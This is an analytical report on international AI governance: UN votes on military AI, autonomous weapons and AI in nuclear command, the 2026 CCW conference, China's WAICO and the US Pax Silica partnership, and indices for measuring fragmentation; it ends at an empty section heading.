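In November 2024 the United States joined 164 other states in approving a UN draft resolution on military AI, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it. A year later the United States also voted no. Hardly any of its allies followed, so votes on military AI have stayed far more one-sided than the 79 to 57 vote on civilian AI in November 2026. But the majority cannot easily turn its votes into a treaty, because the main talks on autonomous weapons, held in Geneva, work by consensus, and Russia and the United States can each block agreement.

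Governments discuss military AI through four main channels. The United States wrote a declaration and invited other states to endorse it. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The First Committee, where all UN members deal with disarmament, votes on resolutions every autumn. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that these efforts grew in breadth and depth during 2025.

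### Declarations and summits

The United States published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Governments that endorse it promise to check that new systems comply with international law, have senior officials oversee the most serious uses, test systems throughout their service life and keep the ability to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The Declaration does not ban any weapons, and each government judges its own compliance. It required little change from the United States, because the Pentagon had had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012 and ethical principles for AI since 2020. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, most of them American allies or partners, but China, Russia, India and Brazil had not.

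The first three REAIM summits each produced a non-binding text. At the first, in The Hague, governments signed a Call to Action that mainly encouraged further discussion and national policies. The second, in Seoul, produced a more specific Blueprint for Action, which included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The third, in A Coruña, Spain, produced 20 principles on matters such as human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing.

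| Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague Call to Action, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes, as author | No |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña principles, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

Endorsements fell from 61 to 35 in 2026, and the American refusal to sign directly accounts for only one of the 26 lost. Britain, France, Germany, Canada and South Korea signed without the United States, but 50 of the 85 governments at the summit did not. Some may have been waiting to see what the United States would do, and others may have disliked principles that were more detailed than before.

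China's reasons for signing in The Hague and refusing in Seoul are also unclear. The sentence on nuclear weapons was probably not the obstacle, because two months after the Seoul summit Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have been less willing to accept detailed standards from a group that American allies had organised, since it usually prefers to develop such standards through the UN.

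### Votes in the First Committee

The Netherlands and South Korea brought military AI to the First Committee in 2024. Their draft encouraged states to address its opportunities and risks and to share knowledge voluntarily with developing countries, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. It also requested a report from the Secretary-General on governments' views about military AI other than autonomous weapons. The main addition in 2025 was a three-day informal discussion in Geneva, open to all governments, researchers, companies and campaigners.

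Austria began a separate series of resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023. In 2025, Mexico and other states added a third subject, the use of AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The committee votes on each resolution first, and then the same states vote again in the full Assembly.

| Subject | Year and stage | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | 2024, committee | 165 | 2 | 6 | For |
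| Military AI | 2025, committee | 166 | 5 | 5 | Against |
| Military AI | 2025, Assembly | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against |
| Autonomous weapons | 2023, committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| Autonomous weapons | 2024, committee | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| Autonomous weapons | 2025, committee | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| Autonomous weapons | 2025, Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |
| Nuclear command | 2025, committee | 115 | 8 | 44 | Against |
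| Nuclear command | 2025, Assembly | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against |

Counting abstentions, the share of delegations in favour of the autonomous weapons resolutions was 93%, 91% and 92% in three successive committee votes, and 93% when the Assembly voted in December 2025. The number in favour in committee fell from 164 to 161 to 156, but 177 delegations took part in each of the first two votes and only 169 in the third. The United States changed sides, which made almost no difference to the total. The committee figures come from Computer Weekly (2023) and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

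Support also held when the wording became stronger. In 2025 the Assembly called on the parties to the weapons convention to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). In October 2026 the committee approved a call to negotiate such an instrument, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 states in favour.

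In 2025, the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi voted against the UN General Assembly's resolution on military AI in general. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained, though Argentina had not abstained in 2024. The United States was the only NATO member to vote no or abstain. China did neither, although it abstained on autonomous weapons.

### The American explanation

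The United States told the committee in November 2025 that it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It warned that the resolution might be the first step towards a global regime with centralised control over AI and American forces, which it said would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The American delegate also called his country the "gold standard" for the use of AI and welcomed talks outside the UN, but did not mention the Political Declaration. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, considers the American objections consistent with President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI.

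The resolution was a small step. The planned three days of discussion would cost the UN about $77,600, mostly for interpretation, according to the committee secretary's figures in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). No state had to attend or accept any conclusion. The American argument is stronger as a worry about later steps, because the Dutch sponsor said the process had no fixed endpoint and states would define one together. A government that wants no binding rules could reasonably see that as a risk, but it could also have attended and opposed any binding rule that others proposed.

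The American delegation also objected on legal grounds to references to international human rights law, which protects people from their own governments in peacetime as well as in war. The laws of war place fewer limits on killing enemy soldiers. India made the same objection and abstained on the two paragraphs concerned, but still voted for the resolution as a whole. The United States could have done the same, and in 2024 it had voted for a text with similar language on human rights law.

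The United States stayed away from the Geneva discussion of 15–17 June 2026, the first meeting of its kind under the UN (Klare, 2026).

The United States has also turned against arms control texts unrelated to AI. At the meeting where it voted against the military AI draft, it cast the only vote against a text on environmental standards in disarmament agreements. In October 2026 it also cast the only vote against a resolution on illegal trade in small arms, which passed by 178 votes to 1. The committee had approved that yearly text without a vote from 2022 to 2025, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). The change on military AI may therefore be part of a wider change in American policy towards the UN.

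### AI and nuclear command

The resolution on nuclear weapons divided states much more. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states abolish nuclear weapons. NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that the sponsors feared technical faults in AI could lead to an accidental launch.

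Six of the nine states with nuclear weapons voted no in the Assembly: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China, India and Pakistan did not vote no. The other three no votes came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, which have no nuclear weapons.

Britain, France and the United States had already promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they did not object to the resolution in order to let AI launch them. The resolution is wider than that promise because it also covers command and communications systems, which include early warning sensors and message networks where automation can be useful. The three governments may also have objected to the UN demanding something they had offered voluntarily. In that case, governments that largely agree on the most important rule for nuclear forces would be disputing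 who can set the rules.

The vote on AI seems to reflect an older division over nuclear weapons. The text on AI received 118 votes, with 44 abstentions. On the same day, the Assembly backed the treaty banning nuclear weapons by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. Many of the abstentions on AI probably came from allies that rely on American nuclear weapons and oppose the ban. If so, a state's position on nuclear weapons mattered more to its vote on AI than its standing in AI.

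### The conference in Geneva

Only one of the four tracks, the talks under the weapons convention, could add a binding protocol to an existing treaty. Many governments want to prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and to regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would prohibit unpredictable systems and those that target people directly, and would restrict all others. China has also supported a ban, but on a much narrower class of weapons. Under the definition it proposed in 2022, a weapon would have to meet several conditions at once, including that nobody could stop it after launch, so an army could avoid the ban by adding an off switch.

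The convention's 128 parties held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

Supporters tried to save the proposal by weakening it, as Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By the last night, supporters had accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, they offered to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions but left open whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to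 "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

Løvold writes for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, and he blames both the United States and Russia in his headline. His account of the final hours supports the charge against Russia better, because he describes specific Russian objections but no specific American ones. He does say that both countries weakened the text earlier in the week and an expert report in September. A government that dislikes a proposal can also let another country block it, so it is hard to know whether the United States would have accepted the last version if Russia had.

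The parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. The experts will also recommend its legal form, possibly a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). 72news.ru repeated a Russian newspaper's claim that the UN had postponed discussion of AI weapons until 2028. This misreads the decision, because the work continues and 2028 is its deadline. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) more accurately describes states as delaying the rules themselves.

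The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Both are right about the text, but any one of the 128 parties can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

The requirement for consensus explains much of the difference between New York, where 163 states supported negotiations in October, and Geneva, where they could not start them in November. Suppose each of the 128 parties had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others. All of them would accept it only about 28% of the time:

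0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28

This is only a rough illustration, because real governments influence one another, but it shows that a proposal can fail even if no country has a large lead in AI.

Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as opponents of landmines did. Løvold thinks they will now have to. But the two-year mandate gives cautious governments a reason to wait, and a treaty without Russia, the United States and Israel would not bind three of the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons. It could still influence them by making such weapons harder to sell or defend in public. Unlike landmines, autonomous weapons may become more valuable to a strong army over time, which would make them harder to give up.

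### Do the opponents share a lead?

The December 2025 vote on the military AI resolution suggests that being ahead in AI does not make governments refuse limits. Six countries, counting Hong Kong as part of China, produced at least one of the notable models that Stanford HAI lists for that year: the United States, China, South Korea, Canada, France and Britain. Of these, only the United States voted against the resolution, and none of the others abstained. South Korea had helped write it. Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voted no, though none of them produced a model on the list.

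A list of notable models is a poor measure of military AI, but battlefield experience does not reliably predict a country's vote either. Russia has used drones with autonomous functions in Ukraine, and Israel has used AI to help select targets in Gaza. Both may want to protect methods they already use. Yet Ukraine, which has at least as much reason to value AI-guided drones, endorsed the A Coruña principles and neither opposed nor abstained on either of the December 2025 UN resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons.

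Russia's stated reasons for its vote have little to do with leadership in AI. It told the First Committee that the resolution's sponsors were promoting an exclusively Western idea of "responsible use", and that AI could make weapons more effective and reduce mistakes. It also complained that the REAIM summits excluded some states, and that the UN already had a disarmament commission that could discuss the subject at no extra cost. Russia had also voted against the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, which the United States voted for.

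Countries that do not lead in military AI can also fear falling behind. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves if their adversaries did not. Suppose two equal rivals each get 3 points if both limit their weapons and 1 if neither does. If only one limits them, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and get 1 point instead of 3.

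The outside-option model predicts common rules between equals, but in the dilemma neither rival has a lead and they still fail to agree, because each fears the other will cheat. Reliable inspections could change that result, but autonomous weapons are especially difficult to inspect because the same drone may or may not need a human operator, depending on its software. The dilemma explains resistance to a binding treaty well. It is a weaker explanation for the votes against three days of discussion, since the discussions limited nobody's weapons.

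Some countries that are behind in AI do complain about unequal capability. Iran said that a few countries must not monopolise emerging technologies, and called the term "responsible application" vague and restrictive. Mexico pointed to the gap between countries whose armed forces already use AI and those whose do not. It objected that the sponsors were deciding in advance what "responsible" meant, and complained about resistance to clear language on human control. Egypt also wanted stronger wording on human control, and did not want the text to treat the benefits of military AI as equal to its dangers.

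These governments disagree on a solution. Iran considered it premature to say that the existing laws of war fully apply to AI, while Egypt wanted them to apply at every stage of a system's life. Iran abstained on the resolution, and Mexico and Egypt voted for it despite their objections. Their complaints also concern a group of advanced armies, including European ones, and would probably remain if the American lead disappeared.

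## Are rival AI blocs forming around access to technology?

Governments have more reason to take sides over access to chips, models and minerals than in most UN votes, because a supplier can refuse to sell to them. Since December 2025 the United States has recruited about two dozen partners to secure the supply of these goods, and China has collected 38 signatures for an AI organisation of its own. Only Kazakhstan is known to have joined both. In August 2026 Reuters reported that American officials had drafted a letter telling partners to choose. Such a demand could turn the two loose groupings into blocs. So far, though, neither has required much of its members, and most countries belong to neither.

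### China's organisation

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. President Putin backed the idea in February 2026, according to Interfax. No country formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Ten were African and twelve Asian, and the list in 360.ru shows that the rest were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela.

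The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and global governance in line with the UN Charter. Almost any government could accept these aims, but the organisation's functions are more specific. The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems compatible, and supporting open-source software. Kazakhstan's government, which published its draft for public comment before the signing, added that the organisation would deal only with civilian AI, according to Mail.ru.

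The Chinese ministry's account covers the aims, legal status and seat of WAICO but not how members will vote or share costs. Even equal votes might not give the other members much influence. China could have the same position in WAICO that the Soviet Union had in Intersputnik, because no other country that signed in July produced any of the notable AI models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025.

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November the Chinese Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, Yicai reported. Many other governments were interested enough to send representatives to Shanghai but did not sign. The AI conference that opened there the day after the ceremony drew official representatives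 from 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

WAICO is still more of a plan than a working institution. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to do so. On 9 November, China's Foreign Ministry was still promising to get the organisation running. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to Vesti. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and has probably confused the two.

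Governments have given practical reasons for joining WAICO. Dmitry Grigorenko, a Russian deputy prime minister, told Interfax that membership would help Russian developers sell their products abroad. Kazakhstan wanted to learn from other countries and narrow its technological gap. President Xi said at the Shanghai conference that WAICO was a response to calls from the Global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A poor country can want training and cheap technology from China without sharing China's views on censorship or the role of the state.

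It is also too early to call WAICO a rival to the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and described the organisation as a "natural development" of an initiative Xi announced in 2023. WAICO has barely begun, so it is unclear whether its rules will conflict with those of existing bodies. Technical standards are the most likely source of conflict. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, have had a joint committee on AI since 2017. If WAICO's members adopted incompatible standards, companies would face real costs.

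### America's partnership

The US State Department launched Pax Silica, named after silica, the raw material of silicon chips, with seven signatories in December 2025. A second summit in Washington in late June 2026 added ten partners, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, bringing the total to 24, according to AI Central's newsletter article *Tug-of-War*. Japan and South Korea also belong, so the group includes several of the countries whose cooperation the United States needs to control the supply of advanced chips.

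Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* that Pax Silica members gain access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, and that the United States encourages them to start joint projects and coordinate their export controls. Coordinating export controls would be the most demanding part. When the United States stops Nvidia from selling a chip to China, it needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to withhold the machines China could use to make its own. But the Pax Silica declaration is non-binding, so each government still decides for itself.

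At the June summit, 35 countries and regions also signed a looser text, the AI Opportunity Statement. It covers cooperation on research, computing infrastructure, energy and minerals, according to Outlook India. Signatories agree on a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with the United States, wording that commits them to very little.

| | WAICO | Pax Silica | AI Opportunity Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
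| Began | Agreement signed July 2026 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
| Size | 38 signatories by November 2026 | 24 members by August 2026 | 35 signatories |
| Legal form | Treaty, which members must still ratify or accept | Non-binding declaration | Non-binding statement |
| Main subjects | Governance, technical standards, training | Minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing | Research, computing, energy, minerals |
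| What members hope to get | Expertise, technology, compatible systems | Investment, joint projects, secure supplies | Closer cooperation with the United States |
| What members may have to do | Align standards and national strategies | Coordinate export controls | Support the shared aims |

### A draft letter about choosing sides

Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, joined Pax Silica on 25 June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its double membership alarmed officials in Washington. On 14 August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. In the draft, the department warned that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not mention China by name.

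A US official told Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision. The concern has some merit. If a Kazakh data centre bought restricted American chips and then let Chinese companies train models on them as a WAICO project, China would benefit from the chips despite American export controls meant to hold it back. A condition on how Kazakhstan uses the chips would address that danger more directly than a ban on joining WAICO.

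The word "duplicative" is harder to defend. AI Central points out that Pax Silica deals with physical supplies and WAICO with governance and training, so a country can join both without formally contradicting itself. The department also addressed the letter to all 35 signatories of the looser statement, including some that had not joined Pax Silica.

Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether officials would change it first, and the department declined to comment on a leaked document. The draft is therefore better evidence of what some American officials wanted than of settled policy. The day after Kazakhstan signed in July, President Tokayev praised China's leadership and said that WAICO could become a leading international institution. Including Kazakhstan, 37 countries signed in July, so China's count of 38 in November does not suggest that Kazakhstan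 withdrew, although a count of founding members might still include a country that had left.

Forcing a choice is also risky for the country that demands it. Suppose Kazakhstan values membership of Pax Silica at 5 and of WAICO at 3. It gets 8 from belonging to both, but if the United States makes it choose, it keeps Pax Silica and gets 5. China loses a member, and the United States loses only some goodwill. However, the demand works only on countries that already prefer the American side. A country that valued WAICO at 5 and Pax Silica at 3 would leave Pax Silica, and the United States would lose a supplier.

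The threat may not be believable either. If the United States admitted Kazakhstan for its minerals, expelling it would make those minerals harder to secure. A government that knows this can wait to see whether the threat is serious. It also has reason to wait because the United States was itself preparing for AI talks with China that summer, and in September the two countries agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

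### The June order on Anthropic's models

Governments can also use access to finished models as leverage. AI Central reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for anyone who was not a US national. The department reportedly cited national security, and the restriction lasted about 18 days. These details call for some caution because they come from a newsletter, not from the department or the company.

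If the account is right, this is the clearest case so far of a government using a hosted AI model as what Farrell and Newman call a chokepoint. Anthropic runs its models in data centres and customers reach them over the internet, so it can cut off a customer within hours. The reported order also applied by nationality rather than location. Taken literally, it would have cut off a French engineer in California but not an American in Paris. American export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, but applying that principle to a product that so many people use every day would have been new.

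AI Central thinks the effect on the market outlasted the restriction. On OpenRouter, American firms' use of Chinese models rose from roughly 11% of the text processed before February to more than 30% in a typical week, and peaked at 46%. One American start-up, Lindy, moved all its traffic to the Chinese developer DeepSeek during the suspension.

These figures are weak evidence that the order drove customers away. The starting figure dates from before February, at least four months before the order, so some of the rise may have preceded it. The figures also describe American firms, most of whose staff could presumably have kept their access. Price is an obvious alternative explanation, since the leading Chinese models cost 60–90% less than the best American ones for the same amount of text, and Lindy expected to save millions of dollars. Figures for European or Asian companies before and after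 12 June would be a much better test.

Even a short suspension can change what a careful customer does. Suppose a company would lose $100,000 a day without its usual model, or $1.8 million over 18 days, and that keeping a second model ready costs $300,000 a year. The second model is worth paying for if the company puts the yearly chance of such a suspension above

300,000 / 1,800,000 ≈ 17%

A company that put the chance of losing access at 5% before June and 20% afterwards would start paying for a backup, even though access had returned. The backup would help only if it were outside the same government's control, so the company could use an open-weight model on its own servers but not a second American service.

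Allied governments did not visibly turn away from the United States. The suspension would have lasted until about 30 June, and the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in late June. But joining does not show that they were content, because they had probably decided to join before the order, and Pax Silica concerns supply chains, not access to models. A government that fears being cut off can seek closer ties with the supplier to make this less likely, reduce its dependence, or do both.

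American companies disagreed openly about Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July a trade group, the Little Tech Association, sent the White House a letter from 179 start-ups that wanted to keep access to them. Two days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, shared an open letter defending open-weight development that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity had signed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for tighter restrictions, arguing that Chinese models could give China a military advantage or help people carry out biological and cyber attacks. Both sides had commercial interests. Start-ups benefit from cheap models and Nvidia sells chips to run them, while Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers. Those interests make it harder for Washington to win the whole industry's support for using access as leverage, though they don't settle who is right about the risks.

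### Withholding technology and selling it

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule extending the restrictions to most of the world. The rule let eighteen allies and partners buy freely but limited how many chips many other friendly countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, could import. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it.

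In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete packages of American AI. Groups of companies offer a foreign buyer chips, data systems, models, security and applications together, and the government can help with loans and diplomacy. The aim is for American technology to become the standard abroad before Chinese technology does. A package also deepens the buyer's dependence, because any replacement for one part has to work with all the others.

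Withholding technology from some countries makes it harder to sell to others. A government that orders an American AI package is planning many years ahead, so every restriction on another buyer makes it wonder whether it will be next. The United States can reassure buyers by promising not to cut them off, but it then loses some of its leverage over them.

How much a supplier can threaten depends on what it has sold. Some goods stay with the buyer and others do not:

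| What a country relies on | What the supplier can do later |
|---|---|
| A model that runs on the developer's servers | Cut off access within hours |
| A data centre that a foreign company owns | End the contract or follow its home government's orders |
| Chips the country has already bought | Refuse repairs, software updates and replacements |
| An open-weight model the country has downloaded | Keep later versions private |
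| Imported minerals | Stop shipments, which hurts once stocks run out |

China's strongest offer, shown in the fourth row, is that its developers publish the weights of many of their models. This makes Chinese technology attractive to governments that worry about a sudden American order, and WAICO's support for open-source software fits the same strategy. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing new models, foreign users would keep the versions they had, but these would become outdated over months or years. The restriction would also remove Chinese models' main advantage over American ones for buyers who value independence.

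Chinese models therefore give China influence more than control. A developer can shape which tools people learn and what its model refuses to discuss, even when it can't switch the model off. A country that wants to end that influence can retrain the model or move to another, which costs far less than replacing chips.

### Domestic systems and hedging

Many middle powers try to avoid dependence on either side by developing their own AI, which governments often call sovereign AI. In 2025 South Korea chose five teams of companies to build national models with government support. India approved a programme of about $1.25 billion in 2024 to subsidise computing power and domestic models. Two Swiss universities and the country's supercomputing centre released an open model, Apertus, in September 2025, along with its training data and methods.

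These programmes make a country less dependent on foreign models, but not on foreign chips. The Swiss trained Apertus on Nvidia processors, and South Korea and India also rely heavily on Nvidia. The budgets are also small. India's entire multi-year programme amounts to less than 0.5% of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. A national model can still be useful without matching the most advanced models, for example in languages that foreign developers neglect, or as a backup for hospitals and public offices if a foreign service becomes unavailable.

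Other governments keep good relations with both sides. Malaysia signed the WAICO agreement although American companies run large data centres there, and the United States could restrict the chips those companies send there. Serbia and Georgia signed too, and both are candidates to join the European Union, which belongs to Pax Silica. If either joined the EU, it would have to apply the EU's AI Act whatever WAICO recommended.

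India and Qatar joined Pax Silica early in 2026 but voted that November for Russia's draft on the UN panel and dialogue, against the United States and most of its allies. Both governments seem to treat access to American chips and voting at the UN as separate matters. Smaller countries may find this separation harder to maintain. The United States has strong reasons to tolerate India's independence, since India is a huge market with many engineers, but it may have fewer reasons to tolerate Kazakhstan's.

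### Is "bloc" the right word?

In the Cold War, members of a bloc accepted limits on their freedom of action. Western governments coordinated their embargo on strategic goods through CoCom, a committee in Paris in which any member could object to another's request for an exception. Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO has anything comparable. Pax Silica has a similar aim to CoCom, but its members have made only non-binding commitments.

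More than half of the UN's member states belong to neither WAICO nor Pax Silica, even if the European Union's signature counts for all 27 of its members. Old alliances don't fully predict which grouping a country joined. Of the ten countries that are clearly full members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, seven had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa. Egypt, India and the United Arab Emirates had not, and India and the Emirates had joined Pax Silica instead.

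Pax Silica and WAICO, China's initiative, have almost no members in common, which is some evidence for rival blocs. A person familiar with the American position told reporters this showed that most Pax Silica countries had declined to back WAICO. That may be true, but many of them were never likely to join. WAICO recruits mainly among developing countries that want training and technology, while Pax Silica was built around countries that make chips or can pay for them. Their memberships could differ simply because they offer different things. Countries that would gain from joining both are better evidence of whether blocs are forming, but so far there are few of these besides Kazakhstan.

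The published aims of the two groupings do not clash, so this is not yet conflictive fragmentation. They could clash once each grouping begins to do what its members have agreed to explore. If Pax Silica's members jointly limited exports of chips and refined minerals, and WAICO's members promised one another open access to technology, Kazakhstan could not keep both commitments. Government purchasing could also cause a split that no government had chosen. If a ministry in a WAICO country required AI systems to meet WAICO's technical standards, while an American export package came with its own standards, companies would have to build two versions.

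## How can fragmentation be measured?

In 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI, having supported a similar one the year before. On a standard index of voting unity, agreement fell from 0.93 to 0.91. If each country is weighted by the number of notable AI models it produces, support fell from about 100% to 44%. The index counts every government equally, while the weighted figure reflects where AI models are produced, so a measure of one aspect of fragmentation is a poor guide to the others.

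### Counting who takes part

The simplest method is to choose some AI initiatives and count how many each country has joined. The best-known count is in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. The body chose seven initiatives from outside the UN: the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

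| Initiatives joined | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 23 | 21 | 118 |

Seven countries took part in everything and 118 in nothing. Multiplying each number of initiatives by the countries below it gives 211 participations in all. Dividing by the largest possible number gives a participation rate:

211 / (193 × 7) ≈ 16%

The gaps are mostly regional. In the UN's African group, 48 of 54 countries had joined none of the seven, and in the Asia-Pacific group, 44 of 54 had joined none. Every country in the group of Western European and other states had joined at least one.

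The seven countries that joined every initiative are the members of the G7. This is partly a result of the sample, which includes the G7 statement that no other country could sign. The two countries that joined six initiatives must have joined all that were open to them, so nine countries would have a complete record without the G7 statement.

The sample also leaves out UNESCO's recommendation and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. That suits a study of smaller forums, but it greatly affects the result. The two resolutions passed without a vote, so if they count as having every country's support, no country has zero participation and the participation rate rises to 34%.

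A current count would look different again. The UN's dialogue on AI governance, which opened in Geneva in July 2026, was the first international meeting on AI to bring together every UN member, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Four months later, many of the same governments split 79 to 57 over a resolution about that dialogue, which shows that countries can take part without agreeing. The count also doesn't distinguish uninvited countries from those that refused to come, so it is a better measure of exclusion than of disagreement.

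### How united is a vote?

Votes come closer to measuring disagreement. The political scientists Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland devised an agreement index to study party unity in the European Parliament, where members can vote yes, vote no or abstain, as delegations can at the UN:

Agreement = (max − ½(total − max)) / total

Here *max* is the largest of the three groups and *total* is the number of delegations that took part. The index is 1 if everyone votes the same way and 0 if the three groups are equal. An even split between yes and no, with no abstentions, scores 0.25. For the committee vote on military AI in 2024, which ended 165 to 2 with 6 abstentions, the calculation is

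(165 − ½ × 8) / 173 ≈ 0.93

The full Assembly's vote a year later, 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions, scores 0.92. Russia's draft on civilian AI, with 79 for, 57 against and 42 abstentions, scores 0.17. With 47 abstentions, the disputed higher figure, it would score 0.15.

Turnout differs between committee and plenary votes, so it is better to compare committee votes with each other. The official roll call for November 2025, in the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), lists 163 states in favour of the military AI resolution, 5 against and 5 abstaining. Other accounts give 166 in favour, but the index is 0.91 with either figure.

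The United States switched from yes to no between those two committee votes, but the index barely moved because its formula limits the effect of any one country. A country that leaves the majority lowers the index by 1.5 divided by the number of delegations, or about 0.009 with 173 taking part. The United States and Burundi both voted no in 2025, and each lowered the index by that amount.

The index can even rise when the leading country starts voting against the majority. In 2024, the committee's vote on autonomous weapons was 161 in favour and 3 against, with 13 abstentions. In 2025, the United States switched from yes to no, and the vote was 156 in favour and 5 against, with 8 abstentions. The index still rose from 0.86 to 0.88, because fewer delegations abstained and fewer took part.

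Absences can affect the index more than votes do. The General Assembly appointed the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The index for that vote is 0.95, the highest of any discussed here, but it would be 0.41 if the 72 members that did not vote were counted as abstentions. Some of those delegations were probably avoiding the question, while others may have had nobody in the room, and the tally does not show which.

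Texts adopted by consensus pose the opposite problem, because they have no vote tally. The Assembly set up the same panel by consensus in August 2025. An analyst who gives such texts a score of 1 treats silence as support. Leaving them out overstates division, because the average then includes only texts that somebody wanted to dispute. The United Nations reports that 49 of the 63 drafts the First Committee approved in its 2025 session went to a recorded vote, so this approach would exclude the other 14.

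### Positions behind the votes

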